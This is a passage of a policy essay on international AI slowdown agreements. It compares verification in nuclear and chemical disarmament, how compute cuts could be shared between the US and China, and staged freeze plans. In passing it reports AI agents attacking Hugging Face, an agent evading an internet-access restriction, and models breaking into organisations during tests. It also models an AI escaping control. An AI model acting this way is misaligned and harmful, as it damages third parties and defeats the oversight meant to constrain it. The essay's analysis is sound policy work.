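uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

Suppose a plant takes in 10,000 kilograms of natural uranium, containing 71.1 kilograms of uranium-235. It produces 9,970 kilograms of waste, of which 0.45 per cent, or 44.9 kilograms, is uranium-235. If losses are negligible, the product must contain the other 26.2 kilograms. But if the waste actually averages 0.43 per cent, the product should contain 28.2 kilograms, and two kilograms are unaccounted for. In a programme 13 times as large, the same error would leave 26 kilograms unexplained, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb.

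Even complete records therefore leave some uncertainty, and the inspectors in South Africa found apparent discrepancies that took further work to resolve. In September 1993, the IAEA reported no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete or that any part of the weapons programme survived. This result owed a lot to the South African government, which wanted to be believed and offered access to any relevant site. It also depended on the uranium and production records still existing.

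### Iraq: destroying the evidence with the weapons

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes within 15 days. Iraq declared some weapons and concealed others. That summer, it secretly destroyed many of the concealed weapons, with no inspectors present and without keeping full records.

Over the next seven years, UN inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, filled and empty. They also repeatedly caught Iraq lying. It denied having made biological weapons until 1995, and it handed over a large collection of documents only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in August of that year. Inspectors therefore had good reason to doubt Iraq's subsequent claim that it had destroyed everything.

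In one typical dispute, Iraq said it had made 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed them in 1991. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had provided no convincing evidence of this. His teams carried out more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no active programme, but they could not prove that the missing material no longer existed. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. In 2004, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Later searches found only munitions from before the Gulf War.

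South Africa had also dismantled its weapons in secret, but inspectors could still measure its uranium, whereas Iraq had poured the disputed substance into the ground. Saddam's obstruction made the dispute worse, and some of the governments that accused him had their own reasons for war. Even so, a more cooperative Iraq would have struggled to document weapons it had already destroyed. Parties to a future reduction would have good reason to forbid destruction before inspectors arrive, even when it looks like early compliance.

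### Syria: an incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to avert American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared 26 locations, by the OPCW's current count. Other countries removed all the declared chemicals in 2014 and later destroyed them, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. Al-Bab (2025) points out that some people on social media took this to mean Syria had no chemical weapons left, though the OPCW had certified only what Syria had declared.

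Starting in 2014, inspectors identified 26 gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration, some of which could involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. They had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In 2021, the convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. Members could also have demanded a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, but none did while Bashar al-Assad was in power.

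Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) reports that they had full access to sites and personnel on their first two visits. By May 2026, they had visited more than 20 places, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. The inspectors also had information suggesting that over 100 more locations might have been involved in the programme. If only a quarter of those were involved, the 2013 declaration covered about half the programme.

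In August 2025, inspectors in Syria took samples from decaying buried barrels and found a chemical warfare agent. Samples from January 2026 revealed a second agent. In May, the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites in the coastal and central regions. UN Geneva (2026) reported that the rockets included the type used at Ghouta. UN News' *Syria* reported that Britain's delegate called the finds further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world, while Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame.

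Syria amended its declaration in June, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and empty munitions. In August, inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, a senior UN official told the Security Council (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). It was the first destruction of Syrian chemical munitions they had verified since 2014. The bombs were unfilled, so destroying them did not reduce any stock of chemicals that might remain. In early November, inspectors identified more equipment that they believed had served to make or use chemical weapons, the OPCW's director-general said in a speech (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

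The inspectors had known for more than a decade that the declaration was probably incomplete, but they gained access to the right places only because the government changed. Even then, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Security threats also forced inspectors to leave the country in March 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that the OPCW's director-general warned in October that unpaid dues might force the organisation to cut back its work in Syria.

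The members also relaxed their conditions. They had originally agreed to restore Syria's rights once it had declared all its remaining weapons and facilities and resolved every gap in its declaration. Syria had not completed these steps by late May 2026. But the members had authorised the OPCW's Executive Council to decide in light of "any progress made", and the Council restored the rights in July. It had good reason to reward a government that was helping to uncover its predecessor's weapons. The decision also shows that parties may relax a condition when they want the process to continue.

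### Where the comparison with AI fails

A state that wants another warhead must obtain more plutonium or highly enriched uranium and build it, so hiding a small part of an arsenal preserves only a small part of its power. If the Soviet Union had secretly kept 1 per cent of its INF missiles, it would have had 18. But a developer that deletes 99 of 100 copies of a model and hides the last still has the whole model and can copy it again. Chips are more like missiles because each one has to be made in a factory, so the older treaties are a better guide to reducing chips than to deleting models.

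Copying a file also leaves nothing like the waste from an enrichment plant. Inspectors in South Africa could compare the uranium going in with the uranium coming out, but inspectors can't count the copies of a model this way.

The other difference is time. A kilogram of highly enriched uranium hidden in 1991 was no more potent ten years later, and nerve agents such as sarin often deteriorate in storage. Computing power becomes more useful as training methods improve. Suppose a state reduced its chips according to the chemical weapons timetable while the compute needed for a given result fell threefold each year. After seven years it would have 55 per cent of its original computing power. But with the newer methods, this remainder could do as much as about 1,200 times the original amount could have done at the start:

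0.55 × 3⁷ ≈ 1,200

Methods might improve more slowly under an agreement, so the real figure could be far lower. If they improved 1.6-fold a year, it would be about 15. Even then, a state that met every deadline would be able to do much more than it could at the start.

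## Whose capacity should be limited first

Earlier treaties divided the cuts by ratio, equal ceiling or percentage, and each method suited some parties better than others. The choice is especially contentious for AI because the United States owns most of the chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. These figures come from Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers. They are rough, but good enough to show what the two sides would argue about.

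### What each formula would cost

In the table, one point is 1 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025.

| Formula | United States | China | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 75 | 15 | 5 to 1 | 60 |
| Both halve | 37.5 | 7.5 | 5 to 1 | 30 |
| Both give up 7.5 points | 67.5 | 7.5 | 9 to 1 | 60 |
| Only the United States halves | 37.5 | 15 | 2.5 to 1 | 22.5 |
| Equal ceiling of 15 | 15 | 15 | 1 to 1 | 0 |

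If the United States has 75 units of chips and China has 15, halving both stocks keeps the ratio the same and halves the gap. An equal ceiling of 15 units would cut the US stock by 80 per cent and leave China's unchanged. If each country instead gave up 7.5 units, China would lose half its stock and the United States a tenth.

A percentage cut would favor the United States, which would keep its nearly fivefold advantage while both sides appeared to make the same sacrifice. It would lock China into second place, much as the ratio in the 1922 naval treaty kept Japan's navy smaller than America's. It would also hurt China more in practice. Abecassis and colleagues count 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 231,000 in China in October 2025. If both countries halved their totals, China would have 115,500, so a 90-day training run on 100,000 chips would leave few for customers. The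 United States could do five such runs at once.

Beijing would do better with an equal ceiling. If the ceiling were China's present stock, the United States would have to give up 848,000 chips. China might then pull ahead, because its other strengths would matter more if neither side had an advantage in chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the competition between the two countries, lists those strengths as talent, cheap energy and plenty of data.

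The two governments would also disagree about the starting date. Anthropic's paper cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If the gap is widening, China has a reason to want an early baseline and the United States a late one. They would also have to decide which chips count towards each country's total. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Counting by location would leave those chips out of China's total, while counting by user would add them to the stock that China has to cut.

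### The leader first

The case for starting with the leader draws on *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), in which the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of the nuclear arms race called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction (GRIT). One side announces a small concession, carries it out on the promised date even if its rival has agreed to nothing, and invites a concession in return. The rival must be able to check the concession, and the side making it must still be able to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession is larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side responds in proportion and later tries again.

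In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. They had been negotiating for years, so Kennedy's gesture may only have hastened the result. Mikhail Gorbachev made a bigger concession in August 1985, when he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

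To apply GRIT to AI, one has to accept four premises:

1. The United States can slow down and still be ahead. If it alone halved its chips, it would have two and a half times as many as China.
2. Restraint by the leader is a credible signal, because the leader gives up an advantage. A follower that proposes a slowdown may only want time to catch up.
3. China can see that the United States has really slowed down.
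4. China would like to slow down too, and holds back mainly because it fears being the only one.

The American lead is less comfortable in time than in chips. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead. In September, Trump claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", CBS News reported. A six-month pause would use up a third to half of the lead Trump claimed, but possibly all of the one Anthropic estimated.

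A leader's call for a slowdown is credible only if the leader gives something up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Dario Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slowdown in September. A leader benefits if everyone stops where they are, so the call alone proves little. Disconnecting chips would be more convincing, provided that China could verify it.

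The fourth premise is the most doubtful. According to *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026), Chinese developers and officials believe that runaway self-improvement by AI is still a long way off, and Chinese companies are trying to move faster to narrow the gap. If this is right, they would probably use an American pause to catch up.

One reply is that Chinese developers couldn't catch up so easily. If they learn mainly from American models, slower American releases would slow them too. *America First*, by mtslive, suggests that American companies could therefore slow down together and keep their lead. It calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much each foreign model depends on American ones. Anthropic claims that Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling American models, but it also wants to stop the distillation. If it succeeded, an American slowdown would no longer slow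 Chinese developers in this way.

### The followers first

Anthropic would begin by restricting China. Its argument goes like this:

1. A shortage of chips is what holds Chinese developers back. They have stayed close by smuggling American chips, using them in foreign data centres and distilling American models.
2. If the United States and its allies closed off these routes, they could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.
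3. In a close race, companies release models without enough safety work and governments hesitate to regulate them. A long lead relieves that pressure.
4. Talks with China on safety have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead.

The paper doesn't promise that the United States would use its lead to slow down. Amodei came closer to linking the two in September, when he wrote that America's ability to slow "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian governments. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) quotes this passage. Amodei's second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), again combines talks with China and continued export controls.

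The arithmetic supports Anthropic's position. Its paper cites an estimate that the United States could have roughly 11 times as much compute as China if it tightened its restrictions. The United States could then give up about 55 per cent of its chips and still have today's five-to-one advantage.

But nothing in the plan obliges it to do so, and Trump has given the American lead as a reason not to slow down. A larger lead could also alarm China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how Beijing would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Anthropic's own paper offers a hint. It quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who responded to its Mythos Preview model by saying that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Someone who sees the situation this way may well conclude that China should speed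 up.

Restricting chips may not change what China wants. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. In the model, the follower stops doing this when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, rather than when it has fewer chips.

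A simplified calculation, which is not the researchers' own, shows how that could be. Let q be the chance that China overtakes during an American pause, and p the chance that the AI it builds then escapes control. Winning is worth V and a catastrophe costs L. The expected value of sprinting is:

q × [(1 − p)V − pL]

Suppose V is 1 and L is 4. If Chinese leaders think p is 10 per cent, the bracket comes to 0.5 and they gain by sprinting. If they think p is 30 per cent, the bracket comes to −0.5 and they would rather pause. Chip controls reduce q, which makes the gain smaller but does not turn it into a loss. But if sprinting is itself expensive, a low enough q would make it a waste of money, so export controls could still deter China.

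Anthropic can also reply that the restrictions provide more time whatever China wants. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours tighter controls, says the restrictions need not rule out cooperation. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites his view with approval, but opposes either side using safety talks to limit Chinese models.

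### Both at once

By contrast, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a real pause would require major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify (Philstar, 2026). The employees behind the *Pacing the Frontier* letter also want international coordination, because they think no single company or country can slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

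This argument assumes that each side prefers a joint slowdown to a race, but would rather race than slow down alone. In the KU Leuven model, this is called Trust. Stopping together solves the problem as long as each side can see that the other has stopped.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harder problem, in which each side would rather continue even if it knew that the other had stopped. A common starting date is then not enough, and the parties also need a way to detect and penalise cheating.

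The main danger of insisting on a joint slowdown is that nobody ever begins. Anthropic offered to slow down only if all its competitors did too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses the offer, arguing that at least one competitor would always refuse, so Anthropic would never have to act. Governments can make the same excuse. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't, so America can't. Someone in Beijing could make the same argument about America.

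Smaller steps would make starting less risky. If both sides halved their stocks in five equal stages, the United States would give up 7.5 points at each stage and China 1.5. If China failed to make its first cut, the United States would still have 67.5 points to China's 15, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. If the United States failed to make its first cut, China would have 13.5 points to America's 75, a ratio of about 5.6 to 1. Either side could stop at that point without having lost much.

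### Each on its own account

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) doubts that binding agreements are currently possible. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI whatever the other does. Accidents would threaten the country that built the system, so it has its own reasons to prevent them. The two governments would share some methods for testing and safeguarding models, and each would learn how seriously the other takes the risks. Without that knowledge, he argues, leaders will assume that the other side is ignoring safety.

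He opposes trading chips for safety measures. A government that adopts safeguards only as a concession is unlikely to put sustained effort into them, and if that is all China offers, he thinks the United States should walk away. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and cite the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each leader favoured this policy anyway, so neither made it depend on the other. McGuire wants more from the talks, including some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

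Self-interest may lead the two countries to improve testing somewhat, but it gives them much less reason to cut their chips. A country that slows down bears all the losses itself, while the safety benefit is partly shared with everyone else, so it may slow down less than both countries would want. Sheehan concedes that his approach might be insufficient if the technology develops badly. He defends it as a starting point that needs no trust and might later lead to binding agreements.

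### The chip suppliers first

A few companies control the supply of advanced chips, so governments could restrict chip sales before limiting any developer. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Some opponents of arms control also think the supply chain is the best place to apply pressure. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, name lithography tools and advanced packaging among the ways to slow a rival, in a section they say an AI model largely wrote.

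These proposals are all aimed at China. A version that limited every developer would also stop sales to American companies. If a fifth of the original chips then wore out each year, the United States would have 45 points after two years and China 9. The ratio would still be five to one, so a general halt in supply has much the same effect as an equal percentage cut. This assumes that China's own chipmakers stop too. If Huawei carried on, China would gradually catch up, so Washington would insist on including Huawei.

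An equal halt would spare governments the argument over which existing chips to scrap, and its effects would build slowly enough for either side to reconsider. But the suppliers would lose their best customers, and some of their governments already resent the current restrictions. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American export rules drew Japan and the Netherlands into the contest against their will, and both still resist parts of those rules. A general halt would cost them far more. They might accept one if the United States and China had already agreed to it, but then the suppliers would be carrying out those two countries' bargain instead of going first.

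### Objections in Washington and Beijing

Trump objects that the leading country has nothing to gain. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters after the September summit, according to CBS News. This makes sense if the only danger is that China will catch up, but a lead over China does not protect the United States from its own AI systems, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July.

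Others in Washington say that China would not reciprocate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports his remark and argues that it would be far more foolish not to test whether Beijing is willing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017 and argues that seeing AI as a race is undermining international cooperation when it is most needed.

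Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, say that "Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements, and accuse China of dodging its trade-deal obligations. They also say China wants arms control because it is behind and would benefit from slowing everyone else down.

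The historical cases are a good reason to demand inspections, but they don't show what China would do under an AI agreement. The claim that a general slowdown would help China also fits poorly with Beijing's later response to Amodei's call for one in September. Its Foreign Ministry dismissed his essay as "fearmongering". Sheehan and Zhuang report that the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called it "essentially a 'Cold War script' for the field of AI".

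Chinese state media objected mainly to the measures that accompanied this proposal. Amodei had called for a slowdown together with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. The Global Times said the aim was to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, also in the Global Times, reports that Chinese experts think both sides of the American debate share the goal of "containing China's AI development and preserving US technological hegemony".

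Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than outright rejection among Chinese technical and policy experts. Many doubted Amodei's motives or thought a slowdown impractical, but some influential people told them they were increasingly worried about the most advanced AI and interested in slowing it down. These conversations don't commit Beijing to anything. Still, Beijing's public reaction is a poor guide to how it would answer an offer of equal cuts, because it was reacting to a plan that would have slowed China by force and America by choice.

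### Companies within one country

Rival companies face the same choice with less time to spare. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If every company followed this rule, only a clear leader would ever pause, and it would resume once the next company came close. Two companies with similar capabilities would both continue, however worried they were.

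Several pauses in 2026 give some idea of how rivals respond:

| Company | What it did | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Held back its Mythos model from February to June | Apparently not, since its lead shrank |
| OpenAI | Paused some training in July and August, and again in September | Anthropic also paused some training in August, but had its own incidents to deal with |
| Anthropic | Promised in September to admit independent evaluators | OpenAI promised the same |
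| Anthropic | Delayed its next model from November to January | OpenAI announced no matching delay in its immediate reply |

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. The lead could only have shrunk if other developers kept improving their models.

OpenAI's pauses followed its own failures. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Later that month, it paused training and other tool-using work on its most capable models after an agent got around a restriction on internet access. Anthropic said on 31 August that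 it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, so it had reason to suspend training regardless of what OpenAI did.

Rivals were quicker to copy a promise that did not slow them down. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same, but neither he nor Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was letting others watch its work, which is different from slowing down. The evaluators could still make a later slowdown easier to verify.

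On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic would also try a rule against using a new frontier model to improve its successors during the first 14 days, with an exception for safety research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

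OpenAI responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) mentions no delay to OpenAI's own work. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but it must have trained them earlier, so the releases are little evidence of how it responded. A few days was too short to judge whether others would follow. Rivals could have known about the delay for longer, though, because Anthropic had mentioned it in a stock market filing on 26 October.

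Tech Trenches objects that outsiders could not verify the delay. Only Anthropic knew the original date, and it kept releasing finished products on schedule, including two new models on 9 November. The article concedes that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But GRIT depends on concessions that the other side can check, and a rival deciding whether to slow down would need to know how much Anthropic had given up.

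Amodei thinks a leading company can still influence the others. He writes that rivals become more interested in a safety practice when job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. He also admits that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic therefore draws other companies into the race as well as towards better practices, and that even Anthropic's own practices are inadequate.

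A government can make all the AI developers in its country slow down together. The US government has already held individual companies back. In June, after a US export control order, Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune (2026) criticised these interventions for having few rules and little transparency. Amodei would prefer a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

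Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, fears that established companies would write such rules and use them to keep out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker. The proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. This would spare most small companies, but a newcomer would have to comply just as it began to catch up.

If American companies all had the same waiting period, they would stay in roughly the same order, but their lead over China could shrink unless Chinese developers had to wait too. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, so each 90-day wait could use up between a quarter and half of it.

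## Which steps should come first

Even if the United States and China agreed on how to share the cuts, they would still have to decide what to do first. They could spend a year or two building ways to check each other's data centres, and limit AI development only once these worked. Or they could freeze development immediately, make do with spies, satellites and inspectors, and improve the checks during the freeze.

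### Building verification first

Neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to give up a military or commercial advantage on the other's word. If officials in either country cannot tell what the other's chips are doing, they will assume the worst. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that research done now can make checks cheaper and less of a threat to national secrets, which would give governments more options when they negotiate.

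A government can also pay for work on verification without slowing its own companies or waiting for its rival, so the idea appeals to people who would reject a freeze. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid overregulating for now while they build the capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

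*AI 2040*, a scenario that the American nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes Plan A, a course by which the two governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In a draft, the two countries agreed to a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. The forecasters writing it then realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

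Estimates of how long this would take are rough. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, says the monitoring equipment would need one to two years. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives some reason to expect closer to one year. Its design fits existing AI hardware and could in principle use off-the-shelf parts, so nobody would have to develop a new chip. But it depends on guards, access controls and inspections to ensure that technicians install the devices correctly. Two rivals would have to negotiate these measures, and the equipment could easily be ready before they agree.

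The weakness of this approach is that nobody can say in advance when verification is good enough. A government that does not want to slow down can always ask for another year of research while its companies keep building.

### Freezing first

The scramble plan, which appeared on an online forum in September 2026, is designed for a crisis. It assumes that a president will act only after becoming seriously alarmed about superintelligence, and will then want a deal within weeks. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect, but in the Cuban Missile Crisis about 15 people made the main decisions in 13 days.

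Officials in that kind of hurry would be unlikely to trust a monitoring device they had never used. They would use satellite photographs, intelligence reports, export records and inspectors, and concentrate on the few data centres large enough for the most dangerous training runs. More access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors allowed to stay in a building around the clock might do by hand some of what a device would later do automatically.

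The plan also argues that elaborate cryptographic proofs and secure chips can wait until the government is paying for them. It estimates that fewer than 100 people work full-time on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, and says an emergency deal could plausibly increase that number a hundredfold or a thousandfold. It recommends that the few people working on the subject today prepare things that officials could use on the first day of a deal, such as chip inventories, thermal imaging and inspection procedures.

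Both camps want work on verification to begin before any deal, but they disagree about whether restraint should wait for the results and which tools to develop first.

Scher and colleagues add that waiting could make verification harder. Over time, more chips spread around the world, more factories become able to make them, and AI systems may start to speed up their own development. Some of these changes could make reliable monitoring impossible.

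The scramble plan needs far more political will than either government has shown. A deal depends on both being frightened enough to accept crude and invasive inspections that neither would normally tolerate.

### What a delay costs

The choice depends largely on how long verification takes to build and how fast AI advances in the meantime. The compute used for notable models has grown an estimated 4.1-fold a year. If g is again the yearly gain from better methods, the effective size of the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4.1 × g a year. The table shows how much higher the starting level of a freeze would be after a delay.

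| Delay | g = 1.6 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 year | 7 times | 12 times | 41 times |
| 2 years | 43 times | 150 times | 1,700 times |

These trends may not continue, and a model trained with 150 times as much effective compute is not 150 times as capable. But a three-month delay looks tolerable under any of these assumptions, while after a two-year delay the parties would freeze AI at a very different level of capability.

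The order also depends on how close the danger is. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the director of AI Futures Project, told a Senate hearing in September that there was about a 50 per cent chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. A two-year verification programme starting in December 2026 would finish just then. If METR's simple forecast of 2032 is more accurate, the programme would finish with several years to spare, and building verification first would be much safer.

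### Why small steps can hold where one large step fails

Whichever step comes first, the parties must decide how much to give up at a time. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling imagined two parties who would each give a large sum to charity if the other did. Whoever pays first may be cheated, so neither pays. If they split the sum into many small payments, each can test the other's good faith while risking little, and a party that cheats saves one payment but loses the rest of the bargain.

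As an invented example of how this might work for chips, suppose A and B each agree to destroy 100 units. Each side loses 1 point for every unit it destroys and gains 2 for every unit its rival destroys. If both destroy all 100 at once, each gains 200 − 100 = 100. But if B complies and A cheats, A gains 200. B has the same incentive to cheat, so neither destroys anything.

Ten equal cuts would not prevent cheating, even if either side stops for good once the other cheats. This schedule looks better because cheating on the first cut saves 10 and forfeits nine later rounds worth 10 each. But nothing follows the tenth cut, so both sides would cheat on it. They would then have no reason to be honest in the ninth round, or the eighth, and so on back to the first.

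Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied steps that nobody can take back. A country that has destroyed its chips cannot punish a cheat by restoring them. It can only refuse to destroy more, so there must always be something left to refuse. In their model, cooperation grows gradually, and in many cases it never reaches the level that would be best for both. At every step, this condition has to hold:

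gain from cheating now ≤ present value of all later steps

Returning to A and B, let each cut be 60 per cent of the one before, starting at 40 units, so that the total approaches 100. Suppose also that each side values a gain one round later at 90 per cent of the same gain today, because it is impatient or fears that the agreement will collapse for some other reason. In the first round, the later steps are worth:

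40 × (0.54 + 0.54² + 0.54³ + …) ≈ 47

| Round | Units each side destroys | Saved by cheating | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| 2 | 24 | 24 | 28 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 17 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 10 |

Honesty pays slightly better in every round, and after three rounds each side has destroyed 78 units.

This works only if each side discovers a breach before the next round. If B takes one round longer to notice, A can skip the first two cuts while B carries on, saving about 62 and forfeiting later rounds worth only 25. To deter A from cheating, the cuts would have to start smaller and shrink more slowly. If they began at 20 units and each was 80 per cent of the last, A would save 34 by cheating and forfeit 37, but it would take seven rounds to destroy 79 units. Poor verification therefore makes a safe schedule much longer, which is a strong reason to improve verification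 before asking for deep cuts.

The argument for going slowly is much weaker when the parties can undo their steps. If A has only sealed its chips, it can respond to cheating by switching them back on. If they would notice a breach quickly, two patient governments could therefore begin with a complete freeze on training and destroy chips later in instalments.

All this assumes that a country that cheats gains roughly in proportion to the size of the step. If one secret training run could give a country a permanent advantage, the risk of losing later benefits would not deter it from cheating.

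### Three plans in stages

A staged agreement usually has gates, which are conditions the parties must meet before the next reduction falls due. Typically, the condition is that an earlier step has been verified. Some gates also control when the parties may relax a limit. The table compares the MIRI draft treaty, Plan A and the scramble plan.

| Plan and stage | Declared | Frozen | Monitored | Cut | Gate to the next stage |
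|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, first 120 days | Clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Smaller training runs and chip production | Size of frontier training runs | Large clusters are in declared buildings |
| MIRI draft, after 120 days | New chips | The same | Use of chips in declared buildings | Chips go off if inspectors cannot check their use | American and Chinese consent to amendments |
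| Plan A, 2029 | Large purchases and sales of chips, then smaller holdings | All new training | Data centres, first by inspectors and then also by devices | No chips | Each side is confident that the other hides at most about 1 per cent |
| Plan A, 2030–35 | Almost all AI research | Capability above a shared ceiling | Training and research | No chips | AI matches top human experts |
| Plan A, 2035–40 | The same | Capability above top human experts | AI systems in secured data centres | No chips | Regulators judge further growth safe |
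| Scramble, 2–4 weeks | Nothing fixed | Nothing yet | Rivals' projects, by existing intelligence | Nothing | An initial deal |
| Scramble, phase 1, about 3 months | Companies' commitments in a charter | Training that could produce self-improving AI | The largest data centres | Nothing fixed | A durable deal |
| Scramble, phase 2, no date | Open to negotiation | Uncontrollable AI | Data centres, with new tools | Open to negotiation | A safe method and enough support |

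In phase 3 of the scramble plan, and from 2040 in Plan A, developers would move carefully towards superintelligence.

The plans are mainly freezes and include almost no cuts. None would require either country to scrap a fixed share of its working chips. The MIRI draft goes furthest because it would also require developers to shrink their largest training runs.

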